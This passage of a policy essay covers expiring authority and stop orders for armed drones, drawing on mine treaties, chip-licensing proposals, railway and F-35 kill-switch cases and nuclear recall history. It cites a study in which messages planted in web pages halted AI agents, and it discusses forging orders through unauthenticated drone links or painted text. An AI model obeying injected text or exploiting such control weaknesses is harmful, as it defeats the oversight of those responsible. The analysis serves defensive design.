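Cutting the term from two hours to 30 minutes reduces the average time a drone can keep using force after the commander withdraws permission from 27 minutes to 8, but makes permission 20 times as likely to lapse during an outage. The averages are for drones that are out of contact when the commander withdraws permission, including those whose permission has already lapsed. They assume that permission is renewed constantly until contact fails and that a drone stops as soon as it is back in contact.

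Commanders should also renew permissions early. If they wait until a two-hour permission is about to end, an outage may begin with five minutes left, and the share of outages that cause a lapse rises from 1.8 per cent to about 25 per cent. Renewing every ten minutes brings that share back to about 2 per cent without changing the longest possible overrun.

Outage statistics show how often a term will end a mission, but not how long the term should be. A drone that has lost contact with its commander should keep fighting only while the commander probably still wants it to. If failing to stop when it should would be nine times as harmful as stopping when it shouldn't, the drone should stop once the chance that it needs to stop passes 10 per cent. Where that chance grows by about 2 percentage points an hour, as it might over a long-established front, the drone could reasonably continue for five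 hours. Near a town, where the chance might reach 20 per cent within an hour, it should stop after about 28 minutes.

*Decision Age* (2026), a paper on combining information from several sensors, proposes making a machine's authority to engage depend on the age of its evidence. It also proposes showing that age to operators, whose screens may mark a two-second-old sighting and a four-minute-old one with the same symbol. It leaves the maximum age to policymakers. An age limit could be combined with an end time on the permission itself, because a drone with a recent permission may still be acting on an old report of where the tanks are.

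These figures don't hold if an enemy is jamming the link, because the outage then lasts as long as the enemy chooses. The term of the authority becomes the longest time the force can fight without contact, and a short term makes the jamming dilemma worse.

### Clock errors

A permission loses part of its value on the way to the machine. In Gray and Cheriton's model, the usable term is

*t*ᵤ = max(0, *t* − *d* − *ε*)

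where *t* is the term granted, *d* is the time the message takes to arrive and *ε* is an allowance for disagreement between clocks. In a swarm where messages take 96 seconds to reach the farthest machine, and with a clock allowance of a minute, a five-minute permission gives that machine only 144 seconds. A two-minute permission is useless to it, because it arrives with only 24 seconds left, less than the clock allowance.

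Clock errors are more dangerous when the drone's clock runs slow or the commander's runs fast, because either can let the drone keep attacking after the commander believes it has stopped. The opposite errors only stop it early. A drone clock that runs 1 per cent slow extends a two-hour permission by about 73 seconds. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by only a second or two a day, so the greater danger is a clock that resets after a power failure, or one that sets itself by satellite signals an enemy can imitate.

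If the permission states a duration, the drone's clock only has to run at roughly the right speed and doesn't have to be set to the correct time. But if the drone starts counting when the message arrives, a 20-minute delay in a relay extends the permission by 20 minutes. Counting from when the drone sent its renewal request is safer, but it requires the drone to transmit, which may reveal its position.

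### Drifting mines and the one-hour rule

Governments required some weapons to become harmless on their own long before any weapon could be recalled by radio. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking civilian boats after the war ended. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the State Department's published text, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

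The rule for unanchored mines sets a timer that starts when control ends, much like a modern default for a lost communications link. The other two rules take effect after a specific event rather than a set time. An armed drone could follow all three by disarming itself after an hour without contact, on leaving its area, or after an attack that misses.

The convention is much weaker on mines that stay anchored. Countries at war promise only to "do their utmost" to make these harmless "within a limited time". Countries without mines of the required design had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applies only if every country in the war is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, says it has therefore never strictly applied in any war. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, which leaves out modern ones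 triggered by a ship's magnetism or sound. The article nonetheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law.

### The 1996 figures for landmines

UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the text of a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets more exact limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

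In a field of 960 such mines, up to 96 could outlast the first deadline and about one could outlast the second. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail at most 1% of the time. The backup is a good model for other weapons because it doesn't depend on any part working at the deadline. A mine with a dead battery can't sense a victim, although it still contains explosive.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. Some mines that spray fragments in one direction need no fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rates for them. It excludes anti-ship mines. It let governments delay applying the self-destruction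 rules to older mines for up to nine years.

### How reliable the timers are

The Pentagon says its mines do far better than the protocol requires. In a 2020 statement reproduced by Army Recognition, it put the chance that a mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. Good Morning America reported that the stockpile held more than seven million mines, with timers that soldiers can set for anywhere from hours to 30 days. At the Pentagon's rate, about 42 of every seven million mines would still be active after their set period.

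Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 500,000 mines in a row without a failure. The rate probably comes partly from multiplying the failure rates of the two mechanisms, which assumes that heat, damp or age never disables both.

FCNL (2021), a Quaker group that lobbies against landmines, reports expert warnings that self-destruct mechanisms often fail and can leave mines dangerous for decades. Even if the true failure rate were 100 times the Pentagon's figure, about 4,200 of the seven million mines would stay active, still within the treaty limit of one in 1,000. But the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that production ended in 1997 and describes the failure rates of such old mines as unpredictable and often unknown.

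An army that adopts expiring permissions for drones should therefore test them on old drones that have been through rough weather, and count how many keep fighting after their permission expires. The treaty's 10 per cent would be a very poor standard for drones, since 100 out of 1,000 could keep attacking after a truce. A small drone's battery normally runs out within minutes, but one that lands and waits beside a road could stay dangerous for weeks.

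### Landmine policy in 2026

Governments have loosened their rules on mines, which makes the timers more important. On 2 December 2025 Hegseth cancelled the previous restrictions and ordered a new policy within 90 days. His memorandum, Department of War (2025), sets interim rules until he signs the new policy. However they lay mines, American forces may use only those that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup. The rules set no geographic limits. Combatant commanders can approve the use of mines themselves but must tell the secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. The services may also buy systems that a soldier can switch on remotely when a threat appears and off when it has passed.

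*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 treaty in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow in early 2026. That treaty bans all anti-personnel mines set off by their victims, including those with timers. The five countries still belong to the 1996 protocol, so its weaker rules now matter more.

*US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that a driverless version of the Volcano mine dispenser laid two minefields without human help in tests in Michigan in May. The Volcano can spread up to 960 mines over about 13 hectares. Soldiers could stop the truck, but the timer may be the only way to stop mines already on the ground.

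### Expiring licences for AI chips

Researchers have proposed similar limits for the chips that run AI. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a regulator would send each chip a signed licence for a set number of clock cycles, the basic steps of a processor. The chip would count down the cycles and halt at zero unless it had another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which a chip with an expired licence may keep running at reduced capacity.

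Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the check into the chip's circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks", each controlling some minor but essential operation, such as routing data. A block's allowance of operations starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. To obtain a licence, the block generates a random number, and the authorizer signs a reply that works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a leading Nvidia chip.

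Petrie chose expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Drones without antennas pose the same problem. Counting operations also avoids the need for a trusted clock. An army could limit a drone to two attacks, but the drone might make the second a month after a truce, so a weapon needs an end time as well as a count.

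The chip proposals also depend heavily on the keys that sign the licences. Someone who steals the keys can authorize any chip indefinitely, and someone who destroys every copy permanently disables all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure does no harm. Licences of that length may suit a data centre but are too long for a drone near a town.

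He leaves open who would decide on renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how governments or international bodies could use licences to pause AI development. If the same chips went into weapons, those bodies could also disarm an army by withholding renewals. To prevent this, an army would have to sign its own licences or buy chips without the lock. Drones of the type that hit Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial Nvidia computer, so the licensor could gain the power to disable weapons it never knew existed.

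### Who renews, and how carefully

Whoever can renew the authority to use force can keep a force fighting, so that power belongs with whoever could have authorized the mission. The difficulty is the number of decisions. If 200 drones each had a half-hour permission, an officer renewing them separately would have to approve one every nine seconds. The officer would soon approve them all without reviewing them, or ask for software to do it.

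*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem in office software. Asking people to approve an agent's actions too often tires them into granting blanket permission, while asking too rarely leaves outdated permissions in force. Legislatures can fall into the same habit. Germany's parliament usually limits military missions abroad to a year, and it repeatedly renewed its Afghanistan mission for nearly two decades.

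Authority can also keep being renewed when nobody is making a decision. Trains have long had a pedal that the driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack at Waterfall, near Sydney, and the inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal down. The train derailed at speed, killing him and six passengers.

An army could split the job of renewal between software and an officer. Software would renew each drone's permission every few minutes, as long as it could reach the drone and no monitor had flagged a problem. An officer would renew the mission every few hours, and the software could not extend any permission past the officer's deadline. A drone that lost its link would stop within minutes, and the whole force would stop within hours if no officer renewed the mission. The officer's screen should show what has changed since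 the last renewal, such as a new report of civilians, and the officer should have to give a reason for continuing.

*CreepScope* (2026), a study of AI agents' permissions, tests a stricter "step lease" that expires after one step of a task. A weapon could similarly have permission for a single attack. But the study relied on a program with advance information about which permissions each step needed, and commanders have no such program. Musandu (2014) proposed time-stamped keys for autonomous weapons, but the weapon itself would generate a new key each time it sensed a target. The keys would record the weapon's decisions, but nobody could stop it simply by not renewing its permission.

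Expiry could be especially valuable in domestic deployments. If armed machines in Seoul had needed the National Assembly speaker's consent to operate for more than an hour, a deployment at 10.30 p.m. on the night of martial law would have lapsed by 11.30, before the first helicopters landed, and nobody would have had to climb the Assembly's fence to stop it. But plotters who captured the speaker could disarm the government by waiting an hour, so air defences and border units should not depend on that consent.

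### When permission runs out during a defence

Expiry does the most harm when a machine is protecting somebody. An air defence battery whose permission ends at 3 a.m. might shut down with six missiles still incoming. Renewing the permission early prevents most such accidents while the communications link works. If the link fails and the battery has a crew beside it, the crew can renew the permission on the spot.

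When its authorization expires, an unattended machine could lose some of its authority instead of all of it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses the power to act but may still analyse and recommend. Similarly, an air-defence battery could stop engaging aircraft but continue to engage ballistic missiles heading for the city it defends. Aircraft would still be at risk, because the battery could mistake one for a missile, as a Patriot did when it shot down an American jet in 2003.

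Another option is a grace period that lets the battery finish repelling an attack that began before the deadline. The grace period would end once five minutes had passed without a new missile, or after half an hour at most. Without the half-hour limit, an enemy could keep the battery in automatic operation all night by firing one missile every four minutes, and the battery might eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft. Attack drones need a grace period less, since they can usually break off and return another day.

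Soldiers in retreat could renew the authority of the drones covering them to use force. A signal from a nearby handset is harder to jam than one from a distant headquarters, and the soldiers know whether they still need help. They may not know that their government has signed a truce, so the drones should accept only two or three local renewals of ten minutes each.

Commanders should also stagger the times at which permissions expire. If the permissions of 200 drones all expire at 3:00 a.m., an enemy who learns of it will jam the link at 2:50 and attack at 3:01. If the expiry times are spread evenly over half an hour, about seven drones drop out each minute, which gives the commander some time to restore contact or bring up soldiers. But the last drone then stops half an hour after the first, so a government that wants to promise a truce has to count from the latest expiry time.

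## Forged orders, jamming and backdoors

If a government can halt its whole force for a truce, an enemy could try to halt it with a forged order. Shooting down 200 drones takes at least 200 accurate shots, whereas one forged message could stop them all and leave them intact on the ground, where the enemy may be able to collect them. Because the owner would change the keys after the first use, a sensible enemy would save the forged order for the first half hour of an offensive.

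Some attackers want to prevent a genuine stop. For example, a faction that opposes a truce could block the order to carry it out. Many safeguards against false stops also make genuine ones easier to block.

### Five kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker needs | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who forges or replays an order | A way to reach the machines, and machines that don't check the sender | Every machine that accepts the order |
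| Outsider who blocks signals | Enough jamming to cut every link | Machines that hold fire when they lose contact |
| Insider with real credentials | A key, and a motive or somebody's threat | Whatever the key covers |
| Supplier | A service, update or part the force can't do without | Everything that depends on it, at once or over months |
| Enemy in the supply chain | Access to a chip or program before delivery, and a way to trigger it later | Every machine with that part |

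A jammer can stop the machines without cryptographic keys because they halt by default when they lose contact. ThaiCERT's *GSM-R Railway Communication System Outage Across Germany Causes Widespread Train Service Suspension* describes a civilian equivalent, in which the loss of a radio network halted trains, although there was no evidence of an attack. A jammer has to keep transmitting, so the stop ends when somebody finds and destroys it, whereas a forged stand-down order lasts until the owner notices and reverses it.

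### Forged stops on the railways

The clearest real case of forged stop orders comes from Poland. Over a weekend in August 2023, people broadcast the railways' "radio-stop" signal, which applies the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. Notes from Poland (2023) reports delays on more than 20 services in the north-west and several halted trains in the north-east, where police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. Someone also played the Russian anthem over railway radios. A deputy interior minister saw the broadcasts as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, while the cybersecurity website Niebezpiecznik thought they were a prank.

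The railway's stop signal was unencrypted and required no authentication. This is reasonable for a railway, where a false stop mostly causes delays, and the network's operator said the passengers had never been in danger. If an armed force used the same design, its enemy could also order it to halt.

American freight trains have a similar weakness. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, says in its advisory *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* that an attacker could send brake commands to the device at the rear of a train. The link relies on a checksum, which detects garbled messages but doesn't identify the sender. CISA knows of no attack that has exploited this weakness, so the advisory is evidence only that one is possible.

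### Drones that obey anyone

Many small drones communicate with their control stations through a protocol called MAVLink. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records that MAVLink does not require authentication by default. Unless the owner turns on message signing, anyone with access to the link can send the drone any message. The entry lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for this vulnerability.

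*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) reports that the first version of the MAVLink protocol has no authentication and that signing is optional in the second. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds no robust authentication in either version. This evidence is strong because the protocol is public and anyone can check it. It doesn't show how many armed drones are exposed, since armies rarely publish their settings.

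An attacker who can't forge a valid order may still record a genuine one and resend it later. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, describe a control system that timestamps every message and discards duplicates and any message whose timestamp falls outside a 400-millisecond window. Such a short window could also discard genuine orders. In their tests, round trips over army radios took 839 to 968 milliseconds, which suggests more than 400 each way. They still report few lost messages, so the prototype presumably allows for the delay. An order that crosses a swarm through 24 relays would need a new timestamp at every relay or a much wider window.

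Numbering orders in sequence works better for stops, because a drone can then obey a stop that arrives ten minutes late but ignore one with a lower number than a restart it has already received.

Software that reads text from its surroundings might also accept a halt order that did not come by radio. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) placed messages in web pages to halt AI agents that were carrying out harmful tasks. A hand-written command halted agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in about 53 per cent of harmful runs, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks that agents completed from 79 per cent to under 1 per cent. A message that tried to persuade the model its task was illegitimate left that share at 22 per cent. The study tested web agents, not weapons, and it tested harmless tasks on only one model. But if a drone's software could take orders from text its camera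 sees, an enemy could forge an order by painting it on a roof.

### Captured stations and disloyal officers

An insider's order passes every check because only its motive is false. Rebolo and colleagues point out that encrypted radios can't prevent a captured control station from sending unauthorized commands. The prototype therefore separates a station's identity from its permissions. A commander signs a credential for each link, listing what the station may do and when the permission ends. If the enemy captures a station, the commander broadcasts a signed list of cancelled credentials. Each machine that receives the list closes any link that uses a cancelled credential and passes the list on.

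That defence can also work as a stop order. A commander who can cancel one station's access can cancel every station's, and so can anyone who steals the commander's key. With every station cut off, each drone would fall back on its default behaviour. The design assumes that this key and the office that issues identities stay secure. Machines also refuse new credentials unless they hold a current list of cancellations, so an enemy who blocked the updates for long enough could prevent new connections. I don't think better engineering would entirely remove the risk of a stolen key, because every such system has to trust some key.

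### The F-35

In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. 19FortyFive reports that Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German electronics firm Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that the supposed kill switch was "more than just a rumour".

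The officials responsible for the aircraft disagreed. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that such a thing was possible and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch," according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one.

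These denials are weak evidence by themselves, because the Pentagon and the manufacturer want to sell the jets and the two European governments had chosen to buy them. A buyer can't easily prove that millions of lines of code contain nothing hidden. But the claim is probably wrong, because nobody has produced evidence for the switch and its discovery would badly damage American arms exports.

America's slower means of control is much better documented. TWZ describes sealed components that must go back to designated workshops, and a computer network that manages spare parts and loads mission data, including details of enemy air defences. Laboratories in the United States prepare that data. Wheeler, an analyst, told Fortune (2025) that delayed updates could leave a whole fleet unable to operate. Israel is the only buyer to have negotiated the right to operate outside the network, add its own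 software and do its own heavy maintenance. Turkey never received jets it had paid for, because the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 after it bought Russian air defence missiles.

Withdrawing support would ground a fleet gradually, so it could decide a long war but would be too slow to decide a battle lasting one afternoon. It might work faster on an automated force whose software needs changing every few weeks. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British think tank, says that a country that also relies on America for targeting, long-range communications and munitions has bigger worries than the F-35's data.

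The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said in February 2026 that one could jailbreak an F-35 "just like an iPhone", TWZ reported. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) calls the claim unverifiable from outside. Even if he is right, changing the software would not secure a supply of spare parts.

A Polish train maker may have gone further than withholding support and programmed its trains to stop working. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* (Zubrzycka-Wasil) describes trains that would not run after a rival company had serviced them, although nothing seemed to be wrong with them. The rival hired hackers, who reported finding code that immobilised a train under certain conditions, such as after more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer has denied sabotage, and Poland's audit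 office has not investigated, so this remains a suspicion, though an unusually detailed one. The hackers looked for the code only because the trains had already stopped, so an army might not search its weapons for similar code that would activate only in a war.

### Starlink over Kherson

The best evidence of a supplier cutting off an army in battle concerns Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory around Kherson. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Daily Asian Age, cites three people familiar with the order who say that Musk told an engineer to cut coverage there. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. According to a Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces, surveillance drones lost their connection,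 artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. Ukraine recaptured the town later.

The three people believed Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error. Zadorozhnyy notes in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* that Musk had written in March 2025 that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals".

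I find the report credible because sources inside and outside the company describe the same event, and SpaceX's president said publicly in 2023 that the company could limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks and had done so. But the witnesses are anonymous, and Reuters could not establish exactly when the order came or how long the outage lasted. An earlier account of a shutdown over Crimea was flawed, as its author conceded. Musk said that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it.

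The supplier cut off a service the Ukrainian drones needed, but nobody sent the drones a stop order. The people who lost service could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or something else. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. A force that can't tell a deliberate stop from a breakdown will lose time looking for the wrong remedy, so a machine that accepts a stop order should keep a signed record of who sent it and report it when it can.

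### The Syrian radar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria, and Syrian radar gave no warning. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) traces one explanation to bloggers, who speculated that the radar's commercial chips contained a backdoor and that somebody had sent a code to disable them.

Markoff (2010), in *Not the First Cyberweapon*, notes that the first accounts attributed the radar's failure to jamming. His account of the kill switch comes from a technical magazine, which cited a single European industry source who raised it only as a possibility. Infowarrior's *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons*, a mailing-list copy of a 2009 article, tells the story in almost the same words, so it adds no independent support. The kill switch is a rumour, although the raid and the radar's failure are facts. David Lindahl of the Swedish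 Defence Research Agency observed in De Luce (2011), *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage*, that Israel would have had reason to spread the rumour if no switch existed.

Chip sabotage is still possible. In 2008 a Pentagon research agency planted malicious circuits in chips and tested how many of them three contractors could find. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, relayed researchers' claim that they had found a manufacturer's backdoor in an American military chip and extracted its key. Other specialists suspected a leftover test feature, though an enemy with the key might be able to exploit it either way. James Lewis, a former US official, told De Luce that sabotage of this kind is "harder to do than it looks". The saboteur has to get the part into the right weapon, keep it hidden through years of testing, and still be able to trigger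 it in battle.

### What protection costs a genuine stop

Authentication is the obvious defence against outsiders, and test ranges adopted it when they encrypted their termination commands. But it takes time on slow radios. In the Portuguese tests, a commander's terminal needed about 0.3 seconds to set up an authenticated connection with a control station over Wi-Fi, but 16 seconds over army radio. A force making 20 attacks a minute would make about five more in that time. An army can avoid most of this delay by setting up the connections before the fighting and keeping them open. In the same tests, cancelling one station's control and connecting another took no more than two seconds when army radio carried the commander's orders. The tests used only four computers, including one that simulated the drone, so a large force under jamming would probably do worse.

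A general stop could also require several signatures. Suppose five officers hold keys, and each key has a 2 per cent chance a year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. If any one key can stop the force, an enemy has about a 9.6 per cent chance a year of gaining that power. If the order needs three signatures, the chance falls to about one in 13,000. But if each officer has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable within a minute, the order will lack enough signatures in time in about 6 per cent of genuine emergencies. An enemy could also block the order by killing or cutting off three of the five officers. If one computer stored all five keys, the risks would no longer be independent, because hacking it could expose every key.

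Suppose a force has two independent channels for stop orders, each unavailable 10 per cent of the time and each with a 1 per cent chance that an enemy can forge orders on it. If the machines obey an order on either channel, they miss 1 per cent of genuine stops, and an enemy has about a 2 per cent chance of being able to stop them. If they require the order on both, the enemy's chance drops to 0.01 per cent, but the machines miss 19 per cent of genuine stops. A compromise is to obey either channel for ten minutes and require both for a longer halt. An enemy who can forge orders on only one channel could then cause only a short halt, provided the same channel cannot renew it. However, an enemy who wants the fighting to continue could jam one channel and wait ten minutes.

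A force can also stop in stages, which gives people time to notice a forged order. If ten equal groups stop one minute apart and someone detects the forgery within the first minute, only a tenth of the force has halted. But stopping in stages also delays a genuine halt, allowing 90 more attacks than if every group stopped at once. That is a serious drawback if the drones are attacking the wrong targets, though it may be acceptable for a planned withdrawal.

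Regular drills test these arrangements, including whether the machines reject a false order and how quickly the force recovers from one. The drills take machines out of action, and an enemy listening in can learn to recognize a stop. Drilling a tenth of the force at a time, at irregular hours, keeps the rest available. This doesn't test whether the whole force can stop together, so an army would still need an occasional full drill in a quiet period.

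### Ten keys instead of one

MAVLink's optional signing requires every device in a network to share one secret key. An enemy who captures one drone and extracts the key can forge orders to all the others. Suppose a force of 200 drones shares one key, and the enemy has a 0.1 per cent chance of extracting it from any given drone. The table below shows the effect of dividing the force into ten groups of 20, each with its own key. The last two rows assume that one officer sends the orders one at a time, that each order takes six seconds to authenticate and send, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of arriving.

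| | One shared key | Ten keys |
|---|---|---|
| Drones an enemy can stop with one stolen key | 200 | 20 |
| Chance that the enemy obtains at least one key | 18% | 18% |
| Average number of drones the enemy can stop | 36 | 4 |
| Attacks while the officer sends a genuine general stop | 2 | 11 |
| Chance that every group gets the order | 99% | 90% |

With ten keys, one theft compromises at most a tenth of the force. The ten keys also slow a general stop, because the last group waits a minute instead of six seconds, and they leave a one-in-ten chance that some group keeps fighting until somebody repeats the order. Ten officers sending the order at once would remove most of the delay, but somebody would first have to reach all ten.

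Public-key signatures protect better against the capture of drones, because each drone carries a key that can check orders but can't create them. To forge an order, the enemy has to steal a commander's key. Dividing the drones among several commanders' keys still limits the damage from any one theft. If each key has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen, the average loss is four drones whether one key covers all 200 or ten keys cover 20 each. But the theft of a single key covering the whole force would lose all 200 drones at once, and an army can survive losing 20 drones on ten separate occasions much more easily.

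It also matters which drones share a key. If each group guards its own stretch of the front, an enemy who steals the key for the stretch it wants to attack can halt every drone there. If ten groups were mixed along the whole front, a stolen key would halt about a tenth of the drones in any place, but a commander who wanted to stop all the drones over one village might need all ten keys.

### Whether a general stop should exist

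The case against any general stop is that nobody can steal or forge an order the machines don't recognise. An enemy planning an invasion would know that it had to defeat the machines one by one. Lindahl made a similar argument in 2011 about fitting remote switches to anti-tank missiles for Libyan rebels. He called the idea "incredibly risky" because an adversary might get hold of the weapons and study the design. De Luce also reports that, according to experts, few defence companies would want to add a vulnerable link to their products.

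The argument for leaving out a general stop is strong for simple weapons with no communications, such as a rifle or an unguided rocket. It is weaker for a networked force, which already has channels that reach every machine. Anyone who can update all the drones' software, withhold renewal of their permission to fight, or cancel their credentials can stop them all. Omitting the general stop would not close these channels, and they might be less well protected than an acknowledged stop would be. To be consistent, supporters of this position would also have to give up force-wide updates, but an army that wants to adapt its drones every few weeks is unlikely to do that.

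Local stops are a more practical alternative. Each unit could halt its own drones with its own key, and a government that wanted a truce would order every unit to do so. No single stolen key could disarm the country, and the operators in each unit might notice if an order made no sense. With a few hours' notice, this would probably work for a truce. It would be too slow if a bad update made every drone misidentify ambulances within the same ten minutes. It also relies on every unit commander being willing to stop.

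Supporters of a heavily protected general stop can weigh the chance of needing it against the chance of misuse. If a government expects to need a rapid general stop once in 20 years, and the three-signature rule keeps the chance of misuse to one in 13,000, the stop is worth having unless a hostile stop would do more than about 640 times as much harm as the delay of stopping unit by unit. But an enemy will work for years to improve its odds. If the true chance of misuse is 1 per cent a year, that threshold falls to five times. A country facing an invasion might well judge that a hostile stop would do more harm than that.

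For most armies I would favour local stops for everyday use and a general stop that is built from separately keyed groups, requires several signatures and begins with a short halt. Air defences and the units covering a threatened border should be exempt from the general stop and have their own stops, so that even the most damaging theft of keys would leave the country defended. A small force that one commander can reach by voice may not need a general stop.

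## Why nuclear missiles cannot be called back

Nuclear-armed states have long had to decide whether to build in a way to stop their weapons that an enemy might also be able to use. The United States built one into its bombers' flight plans, but its missiles in service have none after launch.

The decision is hard because nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, but must never go off through an accident, an unauthorized act or a miscalculation. Peter Stein and the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", as Brown and Lewis explain in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. In Feaver's account, officers have tended to worry more about the first requirement and civilian leaders more about the second. Many devices that guard against unintended use also add a way for the weapons to fail when their use is properly ordered.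 A coded lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one if the enemy has just destroyed the headquarters that held the code.

### Bombers that turned for home

In the late 1950s the US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. It wanted them to take off at the first warning, but the warning could be false, so it adopted a procedure called positive control. The bombers flew to a set point on the way to their targets, and crews turned back there unless they had received a coded "go" order. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, headquarters expected to recall the bombers much earlier in a false alarm, so they would rarely have reached that point.

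In a 1958 document published by the U.S. Department of State as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Air Force's chief of staff explained why bombers should turn back unless they received a "go" order. In tests, the order had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. If 100 bombers set out in a real war, about five would therefore turn back by mistake, but in a false alarm none would attack because of a missed message. If crews were instead told to attack unless recalled, and the radios were equally reliable, about five would bomb the Soviet Union after a false alarm.

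The chief of staff was willing to let the bombers take off without a decision from the president because they could be called back. He had already instructed the bomber commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

President Eisenhower approved a slightly different procedure that year, according to *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001). The bombers would circle at the set point until they received orders to attack or go home. According to the National Security Archive, in a trial from September to December 1958, armed B-52s flew around the clock from a base in Maine, and headquarters sent them frequent radio messages that needed no reply. These messages resembled a drone's heartbeat signal, but losing them did not authorize a crew to attack.

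Keeping recallable weapons in the air was also dangerous. Brown and Lewis list several crashes, including one in January 1961 in which a B-52 broke up and dropped two thermonuclear bombs on a farm in North Carolina. After a number of accidents, the Air Force ended the constant airborne patrols.

### Missiles after launch

A ballistic missile cannot turn round. Its engines burn for about five minutes, and then it coasts for 20 to 25 minutes along a path that gravity determines. The only ways to keep it from hitting its target would be to destroy it, disarm its warhead or, early enough in its flight, divert it.

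Missiles on test flights carry explosive charges so that they can be destroyed in flight. During the third test of the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, a range safety officer came within seconds of using them. Deployed missiles have no such mechanism (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, 2016). Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, refused to add one because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all its missiles in flight.

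Officials saw early on that being unable to recall missiles made false alarms more dangerous. Burr reports that in 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. They preferred to wait for proof that a nuclear weapon had exploded. But by 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch on warning. In one false alarm, President Carter's national security adviser received a telephone call at night telling him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Someone had put a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide what to do.

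Since nobody can stop a missile after launch, the United States has concentrated on preventing a wrongful launch. Air Force rules for nuclear software make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States also aims its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, so one that launched by accident should come down in the sea. This precaution works without a radio signal, but it does not protect against a deliberate launch, since a crew can load real targets within seconds.

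### Frankel's destruct link

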